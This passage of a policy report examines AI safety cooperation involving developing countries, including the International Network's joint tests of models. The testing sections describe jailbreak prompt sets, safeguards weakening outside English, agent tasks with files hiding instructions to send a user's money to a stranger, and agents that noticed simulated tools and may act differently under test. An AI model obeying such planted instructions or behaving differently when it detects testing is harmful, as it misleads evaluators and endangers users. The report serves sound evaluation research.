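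India's Pan-African e-Network, which linked Indian universities and hospitals with African ones, had moderate success but suffered from delays, bureaucracy and confusion over responsibilities. Sharma and Munga expect such problems to do more damage in AI, where systems change quickly. They recommend that countries already doing the work form working groups, each with a deadline and a definite product. For safety, that could mean giving three health ministries a year to produce one test, which seems more promising than first asking all 55 African Union members to agree on a framework.

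Sharing reports of failures may take even fewer resources, and it does not require a frontier laboratory. Several countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America are copying India's digital public infrastructure, its common systems for identity, payments and data exchange. Governments can add AI to these systems, for example to decide who qualifies for a benefit. If such a tool wrongly cuts off families in one country, a similar tool in a neighbouring country may have the same fault. A regulator there who hears about the first case can check within days. Malaysia's planned AI law would require a national system for reporting incidents, and the ASEAN network could pass the reports on.

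Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, wants every country to have a minimum of safety infrastructure, whether it builds AI models, borrows them or buys them. He named Singapore's AI safety institute as an example. Few poor countries could afford to copy it, so a shared institute may be the only realistic way for many of them to meet that minimum.

### Conflicting interests and dominant members

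Governments in the same region can want very different things from AI. In September 2026 Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the EU in calling for binding international oversight of frontier models, and its foreign minister proposed a UN convention on AI safety. In November Gobind Singh Deo told Malaysia's parliament that companion chatbots may leave children emotionally dependent on them. The Philippines was concentrating on small businesses.

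These aims are different but compatible. Malaysia and Singapore can both use a test of how a chatbot talks to a lonely twelve-year-old in Malay, whatever they think about a UN convention. Kao also told the Shanghai meeting that there was a consensus that AI must not surpass or replace humans, a concern closer to those of frontier researchers than to those of a small-business ministry.

A more serious conflict arises when the government causes the harm. Segun and colleagues describe activists' fears about police use of facial recognition in Uganda, where the police said it had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects. An institute that answers to African governments would be reluctant to investigate such a system. ASEAN, which works by consensus and tries not to interfere in its members' affairs, would be at least as cautious. Independent groups like those in the Global South Network are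 freer to publish, though the police are unlikely to let them examine the software. Cooperation between governments is therefore better suited to finding faults in foreign chatbots than to investigating abuses by a member's own police.

Large members may also dominate without formal power. The country that supplies most of the engineers will probably decide which languages come first. India already has a strong position in the Global South Network, because two of the founders are Indian, a third does much of its work there, and Singh's team discussed the idea with Aneja months before the launch. The choice of languages is especially hard in Africa, which has over 2,000. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, works on about 50 of them. Segun and colleagues fear that commercially attractive languages will get most of the attention, which would create a new hierarchy.

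A rule that reserves part of the work for the smaller members would protect them better. Excluding the large members would not help, since they have most of the people and money. For example, a group of ten countries could let its five smallest members choose half of the languages it tests each year. The ozone fund's requirement for a majority on both sides works on the same principle. But the smaller members have to ask for such a rule at the start, while the large ones still want their signatures.

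### Small budgets and the pull of development

Money is scarce, and governments choose to spend what they have on other things. Malaysia has budgeted 2 billion ringgit, about $486 million, for its government cloud. One percent of that would be nearly $5 million, enough to run a modest regional testing programme for a year or more. Malaysia's main obstacle is therefore its spending priorities, not a lack of money. Malawi, by contrast, would need richer neighbours or a donor to pay most of the cost.

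Sharma and Munga think that countries should commit their own money before turning to outside partners, because cooperation without it can deepen their dependence. This is sound advice, but it favours countries like India and Brazil. Poorer members can contribute in other ways, such as the time of nurses and translators, which is most of what a test like Sibande's would need. Testing frontier models for dangerous abilities costs more, so a small pooled budget would achieve more if spent first on language and health tests.

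The objection that development crowds out safety has the most evidence. Two consecutive ASEAN chairs have prioritized adoption, and the Centre for Communication Governance warns that the worldwide shift from safety towards innovation could affect new institutes in developing countries. Companies have little reason to resist the shift. Amir Banifatemi, who is responsible for AI ethics and safety at the technology company Cognizant, said at the New Delhi launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe."

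Governments could create a penalty through procurement, which is why Aneja included it among the network's projects. A health ministry can refuse to pay for a chatbot until it passes a test in patients' languages. The test is then part of a development project, so it doesn't compete with the project for money. If six ministries put the same test in their contracts, a company has only one test to take but loses six sales if it fails.

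This works only for systems that governments pay for. The companion chatbots that worry Gobind reach children through app stores, so Malaysia will need its AI law to deal with them.

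## Partnerships between developing countries and wealthier states

Wealthier states can supply much of what developing countries' own safety projects lack, such as money, engineers and, in a few cases, permission to test models before release. They also tend to choose the partners and subjects, and they can withdraw. The most prominent partnership of this kind is the International Network, which ten members launched in November 2024.

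### Who got into the International Network

No African or Latin American government signed the original plan for the Network. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union announced a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Singapore was the only signatory on the UN's list of developing countries. The next day, ministers from India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed a broader text, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

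In September 2024, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, confirmed Kenya as the network's final member instead of Germany or Italy. Both European countries had signed the plan and were potential members, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS. President Biden had received Kenya's president on a state visit that May, so diplomacy may have counted for as much as technical skill. Germany and Italy are still represented through the EU, which is a member.

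The other members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list was the same in July 2026, with Kenya still the only African member and India still outside. India had not signed the May 2024 plan and announced its own safety institute only in January 2025, which could explain why it missed the launch but not its absence over the following eighteen months. India may have preferred to keep its freedom, or the members may not have invited it. Without India, the Network lacks a country with a large public stock of AI chips and researchers who work in many Indian languages.

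### A loose mandate and no common budget

The founding members agreed to work on safety research, good practice in testing, common ways to interpret test results, and "global inclusion and information sharing". The United States was the first chair, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, a fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute. Members had not yet decided how to govern the Network or how often to meet.

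The Seoul plan was just as loose. It listed actions members "may" take, such as monitoring harms and exchanging tests, but CSIS noted that it set no specific goals or mechanisms. Neither the plan nor the fact sheet contains a voting rule or a shared budget. Each government pays for its own institute, so no single donor can close the Network by withdrawing a grant. However, poor members get no automatic help with staff or travel.

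When the institutes' directors met in Vancouver in July 2025, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed representatives of nine of the ten members, all except Kenya. The department didn't explain Kenya's absence, and one absence doesn't show a pattern. Kenya did take part in an earlier joint test of AI models in several languages, which Singapore, Japan and Britain led, as the same department reported in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

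### Why the Network dropped "safety" from its name

In December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the name change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

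Many observers saw this as a retreat. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names, hence the headline of Hersey and Yoo (2025), *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*. The American standards agency then removed the word from the name of its consortium of companies and researchers, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The British announcement of the Network's new focus doesn't mention global inclusion or AI-generated fakes, although the fakes were a main subject of the 2024 launch.

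Another explanation is that the new name kept the members together. The Trump administration had rejected both the word "safety" and the idea of global AI governance. In January 2026 it ordered the United States out of 66 international organisations, but the country was still in the Network a month later. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* counts this membership among the federal policies that include AI safety measures. If the United States had left, the other members would have lost the government with the most influence over the companies that build frontier models.

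The head of South Korea's institute said that priorities had changed, and Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* that Britain had led the calls for a new name. This doesn't settle the reason for the change, because Britain could have wanted both a narrower focus and a name that Washington would accept. The United States stayed on its own terms. NIST said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". That makes it hard to imagine China as a member and could make membership awkward for a government that hedges between the two powers.

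### What the Network produced in 2026

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement about testing, which Britain's AI Security Institute summarised in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Most are basic scientific habits, such as deciding what a test is for before writing it and reporting how uncertain the result is. One point directly useful to developing countries is that tests should cover different languages and cultures, because a model's safeguards may work in one language and fail in another.

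In July 2026 the Network met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference and finished its first guidance document. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, keep records and find out the best a model can do, which is called elicitation. If a tester asks a model in clumsy Swahili for help with a cyberattack and gets nonsense, the model may be harmless, or the wording may be the only problem, so the tester rewords the request and tries again with better tools.

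The guidance is for independent testers. The Network, which now abbreviates its name to NAAIMES, expects governments and businesses outside its membership to need such testers too (NAAIMES, 2026). A laboratory in Ghana can therefore use the document without joining. But the guidance deals with automated tests. The Australian department explains in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) that another language model often scores the answers in these tests. If the scoring model is weak in Twi, it may pass a dangerous answer, so a Ghanaian laboratory would still need people to check a sample of the answers.

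Three members also published papers on questions that the Network had left open in February:

- Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI system in realistic conditions, which means testing the chatbot a clinic actually uses and not just the model inside it.
- Canada's recommended publishing as much as possible about a test while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or evade safeguards.
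- France's advised testers with little money to decide first which decision a test should inform, then begin with small tests and go deeper only if these find something.

Kenya wrote none of the three documents. The French advice suits an organization with few technical staff, such as a health ministry with two engineers, and the Singaporean paper covers something close to deployment risk. Both came out after the Network had dropped "safety" from its name.

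The link between a test and any consequence has weakened. The 2026 work covers how to measure a model, but not what result should stop a government from using it or whom testers should warn. The Seoul plan of 2024 had at least suggested that members monitor harms and safety incidents. The Network is still active and plans to work next on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Britain was its coordinator for 2026.

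### The New Delhi summit

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi lists 87 states, the European Union and IFAD, a UN agency that finances farming, as signatories. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91, and other counts run from 88 to 92, presumably because some governments joined late and some counts include organisations. Only 12 of Africa's 54 UN member states are listed, and Nigeria and South Africa are not among them.

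The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, although the United States had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. The declaration commits them to very little, and neither country promised to test a model or delay releasing one. The word "safety" doesn't appear in the text. A short passage on "secure and trusted AI" recognises the importance of security, voluntary measures by industry, and policies that enable innovation.

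The passage also introduces a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary platform where anyone could find and adapt tests, tools and advice. This is the most useful item in the declaration for a small regulator. A Rwandan official could in principle download a fraud test and replace the examples with ones from local mobile banking. But the declaration names no funder or staff for the platform, which will need regular updates because tests quickly become outdated as models improve.

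According to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), India had "widened the lens" from frontier risks to development and practical uses. This is a reasonable priority for a country with hundreds of millions of poor people. It also suited the investment deals. India's technology minister expected more than $200 billion in investment in AI and related technology over two years, and American companies announced several projects during the week.

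The companies made voluntary promises on usage data and language testing, which the Indian government called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published usage studies in 2025. The promise on languages concerns safety more directly, since a model that works badly in Bengali can harm people who use it in that language, but Nolan mentions no deadline or minimum number of languages.

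Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, was encouraged that companies had made any commitments and hoped that binding agreements would follow. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, complained that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors but left them out of the official outcome. Brakel describes the text more accurately. Whether binding agreements follow depends on later summits, and Switzerland is due to host the next one in 2027.

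Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected central oversight of AI at the summit and encouraged countries to build their own services on top of American technology. India moved closer to the United States that same week by joining Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains whose members already included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel. It did so while hosting a summit for the global South and keeping China as a signatory.

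### The ministers' session on safety

At the closing session of the safety track in New Delhi, ministers, heads of international organisations and safety experts discussed how developing countries could act together to influence safety standards, according to *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* by NeGD, India's e-governance agency. The agency wrote that these countries would otherwise remain "rule-takers". At the same session, Malaysia's Gobind Singh Deo asked for institutions that outlast governments.

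Shared benchmarks and an exchange of information would be the cheapest ways to begin. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring method, so six governments could use one to compare how the same chatbot performs in six languages. Through an exchange, regulators on different continents could share reports of failures. Both would require each government to name an office that responds to inquiries and to let others see embarrassing results, which is difficult when the faulty system belongs to a ministry.

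The ministers do not appear to have set up either one by November 2026. The Network's July guidance could help developing countries write a shared benchmark, and the Trusted AI Commons could host it, but the guidance and the Commons are both voluntary, and neither came from that session. The research groups that launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the same summit have a more definite work plan than the governments.

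### Triangular projects

The Africa–Asia AI Policymaker Network has run since 2022 with German support. Officials from African and Asian countries use it to compare AI strategies and discuss common problems, and have produced a "playbook" for governments writing AI policy. Representatives of seven countries, including Ghana, India and Kenya, held a private workshop at the New Delhi summit, according to *South-South Cooperation driving inclusive development at AI Impact Summit India*, from the German development ministry's BMZ Digital.

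Safety was one of the workshop's four topics, along with infrastructure, data sharing and regulation, so perhaps a quarter of the network's agenda concerns safety. Much less of its output does, because the network doesn't test models and the workshop's discussion paper was about how countries can move from using AI to producing it. Officials who know each other could still pass on a warning quickly, which would be useful even if it never appeared in a playbook. But Germany supports the project it is describing, and it gives no example of a law or purchase that changed because of the project. It also doesn't say how much it pays or who sets the agenda, so it is hard to judge how far the project meets the UN's requirement that developing countries lead.

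The partnership between India, Italy and Kenya is newer. On 19 February 2026, the Indian foundation EkStep, Kenya's technology ministry and an Italian government programme signed a letter of intent to spread AI in African farming, health and education (Werner 2026, *India, Italy and Kenya Launch Trilateral Partnership to Expand Sovereign AI*). The UN Development Programme is also involved. The partners want voice systems that work in local languages and with poor internet connections. Their broader goal is 100 "diffusion pathways", or routes for getting AI to large numbers of people, by 2030.

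This project promotes AI adoption. Its aims include "trusted" AI and local control of data, but not safety testing. Werner mentions no published budget, and the letter of intent is not binding. The partners could add testing cheaply before the systems are built. For example, a voice assistant for farmers will have to recognise pesticide names in every language it covers. The partners could use recordings of people saying those names both to build the system and to check that it doesn't recommend the wrong pesticide.

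Foreign aid also pays for much of the African research that is mainly about safety. Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's foreign ministry have supported the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which opened at the University of Cape Town in 2025. The *Global Index on Responsible AI*, which is only partly about safety, relied on aid from the same two countries. African researchers do this work and choose many of the questions, but Canada and Britain could end a good part of it by changing their aid budgets.

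### When the money stops

The International Network lost a funder, the US aid agency USAID, within months of its launch. In November 2024, governments and foundations had pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated fakes. USAID pledged $3.8 million of this, about a third, for work on safe and responsible AI in the countries it assisted. It was the only pledge set aside for developing countries. The other government money came from Australia and South Korea and went to their own research programmes.

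Two months after the announcement, President Trump ordered a freeze on foreign aid, and on 1 July 2025 his administration closed USAID. It is unclear how much of the $3.8 million, if any, reached researchers. Because the decision was about American aid as a whole rather than AI, partners in poorer countries could have lost their funding even if their work was excellent.

The Network continued because its members fund their own participation. A developing country that had planned to use the aid money to take part would have lost that support. Saying that the Network survived therefore somewhat overstates the outcome, because although the institutes survived, the part of the programme meant for countries without institutes lost its only dedicated funder.

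British aid is also shrinking. In February 2025 the government announced that it would cut aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. AI research may avoid the deepest cuts, because it is cheap compared with food or vaccines and the government presents Britain as a leader in AI safety. But a research centre in Cape Town can't hire someone for five years without more certain funding.

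### When access stops

Even a rich partner can lose access to models. Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests powerful models, and Britain coordinates the Network. Yet NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites a September 2026 Bloomberg report that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities judged them secure. Anthropic had also not shared the latest version of its Mythos model with the institute, and did not explain why.

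The administration reversed the policy in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph, describes the original instruction as a request to the companies. The request was evidently enough, since it came from the government that controls their exports. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change and credited a summit with King Charles for getting ministers and technology executives to talk. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country that depends on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

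Britain got its access back within weeks because it had an experienced institute, an old alliance and a king whom the president admires. Kenya would have had far fewer such advantages. The case also shows that cooperation between a developing country and a wealthier one can depend on a third government. If a British laboratory had invited Kenyan engineers to help test an unreleased American model, the US government could have ended the work without speaking to Kenya's government.

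Dependence on grants and dependence on access to closed models need different remedies. Trained staff and cheaper methods help a country continue its work after a grant ends, but they don't replace access to a closed model. Without a promise of access from the developer or its government, a country has to test open models, which anyone can download. Work on open models in local languages would have survived both the closure of USAID and the American instruction if someone had paid the salaries.

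### Proposals for fairer terms

Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI policy, proposed in a report for the Paris summit of February 2025 that wealthier states help set up AI safety institutes in developing countries. The report, *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* by Podar, Baffour and colleagues, recommends a feasibility study within six months, a funding plan within a year and the first practical work within two years. Established institutes would offer fellowships and adapt their methods to local languages, laws and equipment. The report's eleven contributors came from nine countries, most of them developing.

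Several of Podar and colleagues' other ideas would cost less. They want aid agencies to check the safety and ethics of every AI project before putting it into use. They cite the Millennium Villages Project, which encouraged African farmers to grow maize that some couldn't sell because markets were too far away. Agencies checking a farming chatbot could ask similarly simple questions about who will use its advice and what happens if it is wrong. Donors could introduce this rule on their own, since they already decide what to fund. One of the two agencies the report names, USAID, closed less than five months after the summit.

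Podar and colleagues also propose that northern institutes share their safety reports with southern governments before companies deploy a system in those countries. This would help ministries that can't test a model themselves. Some findings would have to stay secret for the reasons Canada's institute gave, and companies may share information with a tester only if the tester agrees not to pass it on. A short warning would often be enough, since a hospital can keep a chatbot away from patient records without knowing the details of an attack.

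The report suggests agreed procedures for sending experts and equipment to the most vulnerable countries in an emergency. It also suggests consulting governments that missed a summit, perhaps through the Network at meetings of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency. Such consultation would let a country like Malawi comment on the text, but only after others had written it.

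These proposals are weak in that they leave most of the work to northern institutes, which would map the risks, adapt the methods and carry out the evaluations described as joint. Podar and colleagues explain that they wrote the report for the North and planned another on what the South should do. But a southern institute that receives fellowships and reports without a vote on the programme would still depend on its partners' goodwill. A voting rule like the ozone fund's would protect it better.

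Another way to broaden control would be to link the Network's institutes with the UN Scientific Panel, so that the institutes take a more global view when deciding what to measure. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, proposes this in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026). The two would complement each other, since the Network has laboratories but only one African member, and the Panel has members from every region but does no testing. The United States would probably resist, because it voted against the Panel and stays in the Network partly to promote American interests. The Network's other nine members could begin informally by asking Panel members which harms the institutes' tests miss.

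Donors could also improve the terms of ordinary grants without creating a new institution. A contract could require a year's notice before the money ends, let the southern partner keep the equipment and test data, and let it publish results that embarrass the donor's own companies. USAID's closure shows that a government may break a promise to give notice. The equipment and data matter more than the notice because the partner already has them when the donor leaves.

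## Joint safety tests and who controlled them

Members of the International Network have published reports on three joint tests of AI models, and Kenya took part in at least two of the tests. The reports list the institutes that wrote the questions, ran the models and judged the answers, so they are good evidence of what a developing country controls in such a partnership.

The pilot, in November 2024, was small. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three sets of questions. The American institute ran one set in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. No African institute had a documented part in that analysis, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

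### The multilingual exercise

In early 2025 nine members tested whether AI models' safeguards held in ten languages: English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the five-step method.

1. The testers chose 699 English prompts from three public collections. Of these, 251 were about jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its instructions or safeguards, and 148 were about privacy. Violent crime, non-violent crime and violations of intellectual property had 100 each.
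2. The institutes translated the prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the results. This produced over 6,000 new prompts.
3. Singapore's institute put the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, using its free testing software, Moonshot.
4. A third model, the AI judge, labelled each answer as acceptable or unacceptable and as a refusal or not.
5. People at the institutes labelled the answers too, following a guide that Singapore had written. If a person and the judge disagreed, the person's label counted.

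The acceptability rate is the percentage of answers that were safe and relevant. An acceptable answer can refuse a request and still offer help. When a user asked how people avoid detection while downloading pirated software, one model declined to explain, described the risks and suggested free programs. The testers presented this as a high-quality refusal because it gave the user something useful without helping them break the law.

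### Results across languages

The two models had mean acceptability rates of 85.1 and 73.7 percent, but the testers did not disclose which model had which rate. Results in other languages were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, even in Japanese and Mandarin, which have far more available training text than Kiswahili.

Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. Results also depended heavily on the type of jailbreak. In French, both models resisted one type more than 90 percent of the time and another only 20 percent. English was not always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8 percent below the highest-scoring language for one model and 14 percent below for the other.

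In Kiswahili, the gap between the two models reached 31 percentage points for some kinds of harm. A Kenyan ministry choosing between them would learn more from that gap than from the overall averages, because its choice of model could matter more than the difference between English and Kiswahili. Kenya's annotators also found answers that mixed the two languages, repeated the question or answered a different one. In some cases a model refused to reveal a secret and then revealed part of it.

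Comparisons between languages are rough. The Cantonese test used only 148 of the 699 prompts and none on jailbreaking, the hardest category. Translation also changed some questions. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word for "copy", which sounds innocent. Canada's institute handled Cantonese and judged the answers by the law and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. A question about copying a T. S. Eliot poem therefore no longer tested copyright, because the copyright has expired in Canada.

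The reported figures come from one run per language, and a model can answer the same question differently the next time. But the testers repeated the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and found the results consistent enough. Most languages had few annotators, and Farsi had only one. Both models date from 2024, so their scores don't show how current models behave.

### Checking the AI judge

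Reading thousands of answers takes weeks, so a small institute would like to rely on an AI judge. In this exercise, the judge and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9 percent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 percent in Telugu and 10.6 percent in Mandarin. In Kiswahili and three other languages, they disagreed on no more than 5 percent. The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, when a user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair, the model explained what such a test requires and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human annotator rejected it.

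Japan's institute compared the judge with its own annotators on 400 answers from one model. The judge and the annotators disagreed about acceptability in just 10 percent of cases, but the judge caught only 41 of the 81 answers that the annotators found unacceptable. A tester who relied on the judge would have reported an acceptability rate of about 90 percent instead of 80. The annotators could also see the judge's labels as they worked, which may have made them agree with it more often.

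The judge had trouble with culture as well as language. Refusals in Farsi often begin with an explanation, since a blunt "no" can seem rude, and the judge tended to miss refusals that came later in an answer. It also accepted an English story about a gunslinger named Caleb who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but rejected a similar Farsi story whose hero had an Afghan name. Canada's testers saw this as a possible sign of bias. One pair of stories can't establish bias, but it is a good reason for a Farsi speaker to check more.

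### The agent exercise

AI agents can do things that chatbots can only explain, such as sending money or publishing a password. In the July 2025 exercise, Singapore led tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led tests of hacking ability. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of both sets of tests.

The fraud and leak tests gave each agent a task and a set of simulated tools, so no real money moved. There were three kinds of task:

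- a harmful request, such as finding a fake passport, which the agent should refuse
- a harmless request involving a file with a hidden instruction, such as sending the user's money to a stranger, where the agent should do the job and ignore the instruction
- a vague or unintentionally risky request, such as emailing a person whose name matches two contacts, where the agent should ask which one the user means

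The test had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was added, and Cantonese and Malay were dropped. The pass rate, which is the percentage of tasks that human annotators marked as handled correctly, averaged about 46 percent for a large closed model and about 23 percent for a smaller open one. In their best languages, the models scored about 57 and 35 percent, respectively.

Those figures are poor, but the pass rate reflects competence as well as safety. An agent could fail by doing something dangerous, by refusing a harmless request or, on the vague tasks, by being unable to work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out roughly 30 percent of the harmless tasks. A more capable agent might do better on those tasks and also be better at committing fraud.

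With only 156 tasks, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks, and the testers again ran each combination of model and language only once. Some agents also identified the tools as simulated, including at least seven times in English. An agent that does so may agree to things it would otherwise refuse. The pass rates were much lower than the acceptability rates in the multilingual exercise, but the two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

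This time two AI models served as judges. One disagreed with human annotators on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili for most kinds of task. The judges were usually more lenient than the human annotators, though in Mandarin they were stricter. One of the models officially supports only English, so its trouble with Telugu was to be expected.

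For the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU gave two open models 119 puzzles from two collections, with ten attempts at each. Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped analyse the results. The main aim was to learn how much a tester's choices affect the score. Changing the models' instructions or taking away individual tools made no significant difference. The choice of puzzles mattered most, because one collection was much harder than the other for both models.

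### Singapore's red-teaming challenge

Both exercises relied heavily on questions first written in English. Singapore had already tried another approach in late 2024, when it asked people from nine countries to look for cultural bias in AI models in their own languages. Its media and technology regulator ran the challenge in the Asia-Pacific region, in person and online, with Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) say in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that partner institutes developed a method other countries could adopt and that the results were useful for building new tests.

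This approach can find problems that a translated test would miss. Someone in Jakarta knows which stereotypes Indonesians use about one another, but a collection written in English may not include them. The results are harder to compare between countries, because one country's volunteers may be more inventive than another's. Several of the paper's authors worked for Humane Intelligence or the Singaporean regulator, so their praise isn't independent. Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled in a separate American exercise, but they give no enrollment figure for Singapore's challenge and no rates of bias.

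### Authority over design and infrastructure

Adan and colleagues studied who controlled the tests in two sets of cases. They coded the role of each participating institute in each of the three joint exercises, which gave 29 records. They also compared twelve projects that evaluated AI for African languages, institutions or patients. Three researchers coded each of these projects separately, then settled their differences by discussion.

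A tester can have two kinds of authority over a joint test. Design authority is the power to decide what counts as harm, which tasks to use and how to score the answers. Infrastructure authority is control of the computers, data, money and access to models that the test depends on. Singapore had both in the multilingual exercise, for example, because it wrote the annotation guide and ran the main tests.

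Design authority can also be partial. A tester may contribute a question about mobile-money fraud but have no say in how others score the answer. A test is fully independent only if its authors can choose what it examines, run and repeat it, and publish the results without the equipment supplier's permission. Combining the two kinds of authority gives four arrangements.

| | Tester controls infrastructure | Others control infrastructure |
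|---|---|---|
| Tester controls design | "Constrained independence": Sunbird AI in Uganda | "Dependent innovation": AfroBench |
| Others control design | "Execution without design": the EU in the agent exercise | "Extractive collaboration": Kenya in the multilingual exercise |

Sunbird AI's researchers designed a study of speech recognition in two African languages and ran it with about 20 hours of chip time that an American foundation paid for. AfroBench, a test of AI models in 64 African languages, was also African-led, but its researchers needed free credits from Google and OpenAI to run it. Without new credits, they might not be able to test the next model.

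A University of Barcelona team tested an AI system on pregnancy scans from hospitals in five African countries, using a single ordinary graphics card. Ten people at African institutions became co-authors for collecting images, but none had a documented role in the design or analysis. A card like that costs far less than an ultrasound machine, so a lack of hardware did not keep the African hospitals out of that work.

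Adan and colleagues fully graded eight African projects for independence. Only two scored high, Sunbird's study and SAfriSenti, a South African project on the sentiment of tweets. Four others got a middle grade; researchers controlled their design but did not fully control their infrastructure. The two lowest grades went to Kenya's roles in the joint exercises.

### Kenya's role

In the multilingual exercise, Kenya labelled the Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili analysis. It played a larger part in the agent exercise a few months later, writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and the simulated tools for them. Apart from the institutes leading the exercise, only Kenya and France contributed new tasks. Kenya also translated and annotated tasks in Kiswahili and helped analyse the hacking tests. Four of its staff co-wrote each report.

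But there is no record of Kenya running a model in either exercise. Singapore ran Kenya's fraud tasks on its own system and supplied the scoring guide. Kenya therefore gained influence over what the exercise tested, but there is no evidence that it gained the ability to run the tests itself.

| Institute | Exercises led | Exercises in which it shaped the design | Exercises in which it ran models |
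|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| European Union | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There is no record of Canada running models either, although it is a rich country with many AI researchers, so national income alone can't explain who ran the tests. Canada may have been content to supply translators and annotators, knowing it could run the models at home if it wanted to. Kenya may have made the same choice, but with fewer alternatives.

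The UN's lists count Singapore as a developing country, but it had as much control over the exercises as Britain, so control did not divide neatly between North and South. Kenya, however, still depended on a richer partner's machines and rules.

### Strength of the evidence

The finding that infrastructure matters for independence is partly true by definition. Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence, so a team without reliable computers could hardly score high. They acknowledge this, but say the cases also show that no project with control over design alone earned more than a middle grade. That is plausible, but it rests on very few cases. Two of the eight graded projects were also joint exercises, so the African cases and the international ones overlap.

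Some of the coding is debatable. Foundation grants count as infrastructure that African researchers control, because the funder can't withdraw them during the funded period. But a foundation can refuse to renew a grant, and Sunbird would then need other funding for its next study. The difference in durability between Sunbird and AfroBench therefore looks smaller than the difference in their grades. The stated rule also counts free credits from companies as partial control, but AfroBench's infrastructure is coded as external even though AfroBench ran on such credits.

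The records include only what the reports happened to mention. Adan and colleagues list Canada's work on Cantonese and Farsi in the multilingual exercise but omit its work on Telugu, which Vij and colleagues report. A Kenyan engineer might likewise have run a model without anyone writing it down. The documents don't show whether institutes chose their roles or had to accept them, and the researchers plan interviews to find out.

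They also note that the AI judges in the agent exercise did worst in languages whose speakers had little control over the tests, without claiming that one caused the other. In the multilingual exercise, however, the judge did worst in Japanese, although Japan helped lead the exercise, and did comparatively well in Kiswahili. A shortage of training text, a difficult task or a strict annotator could explain a bad result as well as a lack of control over the tests could.

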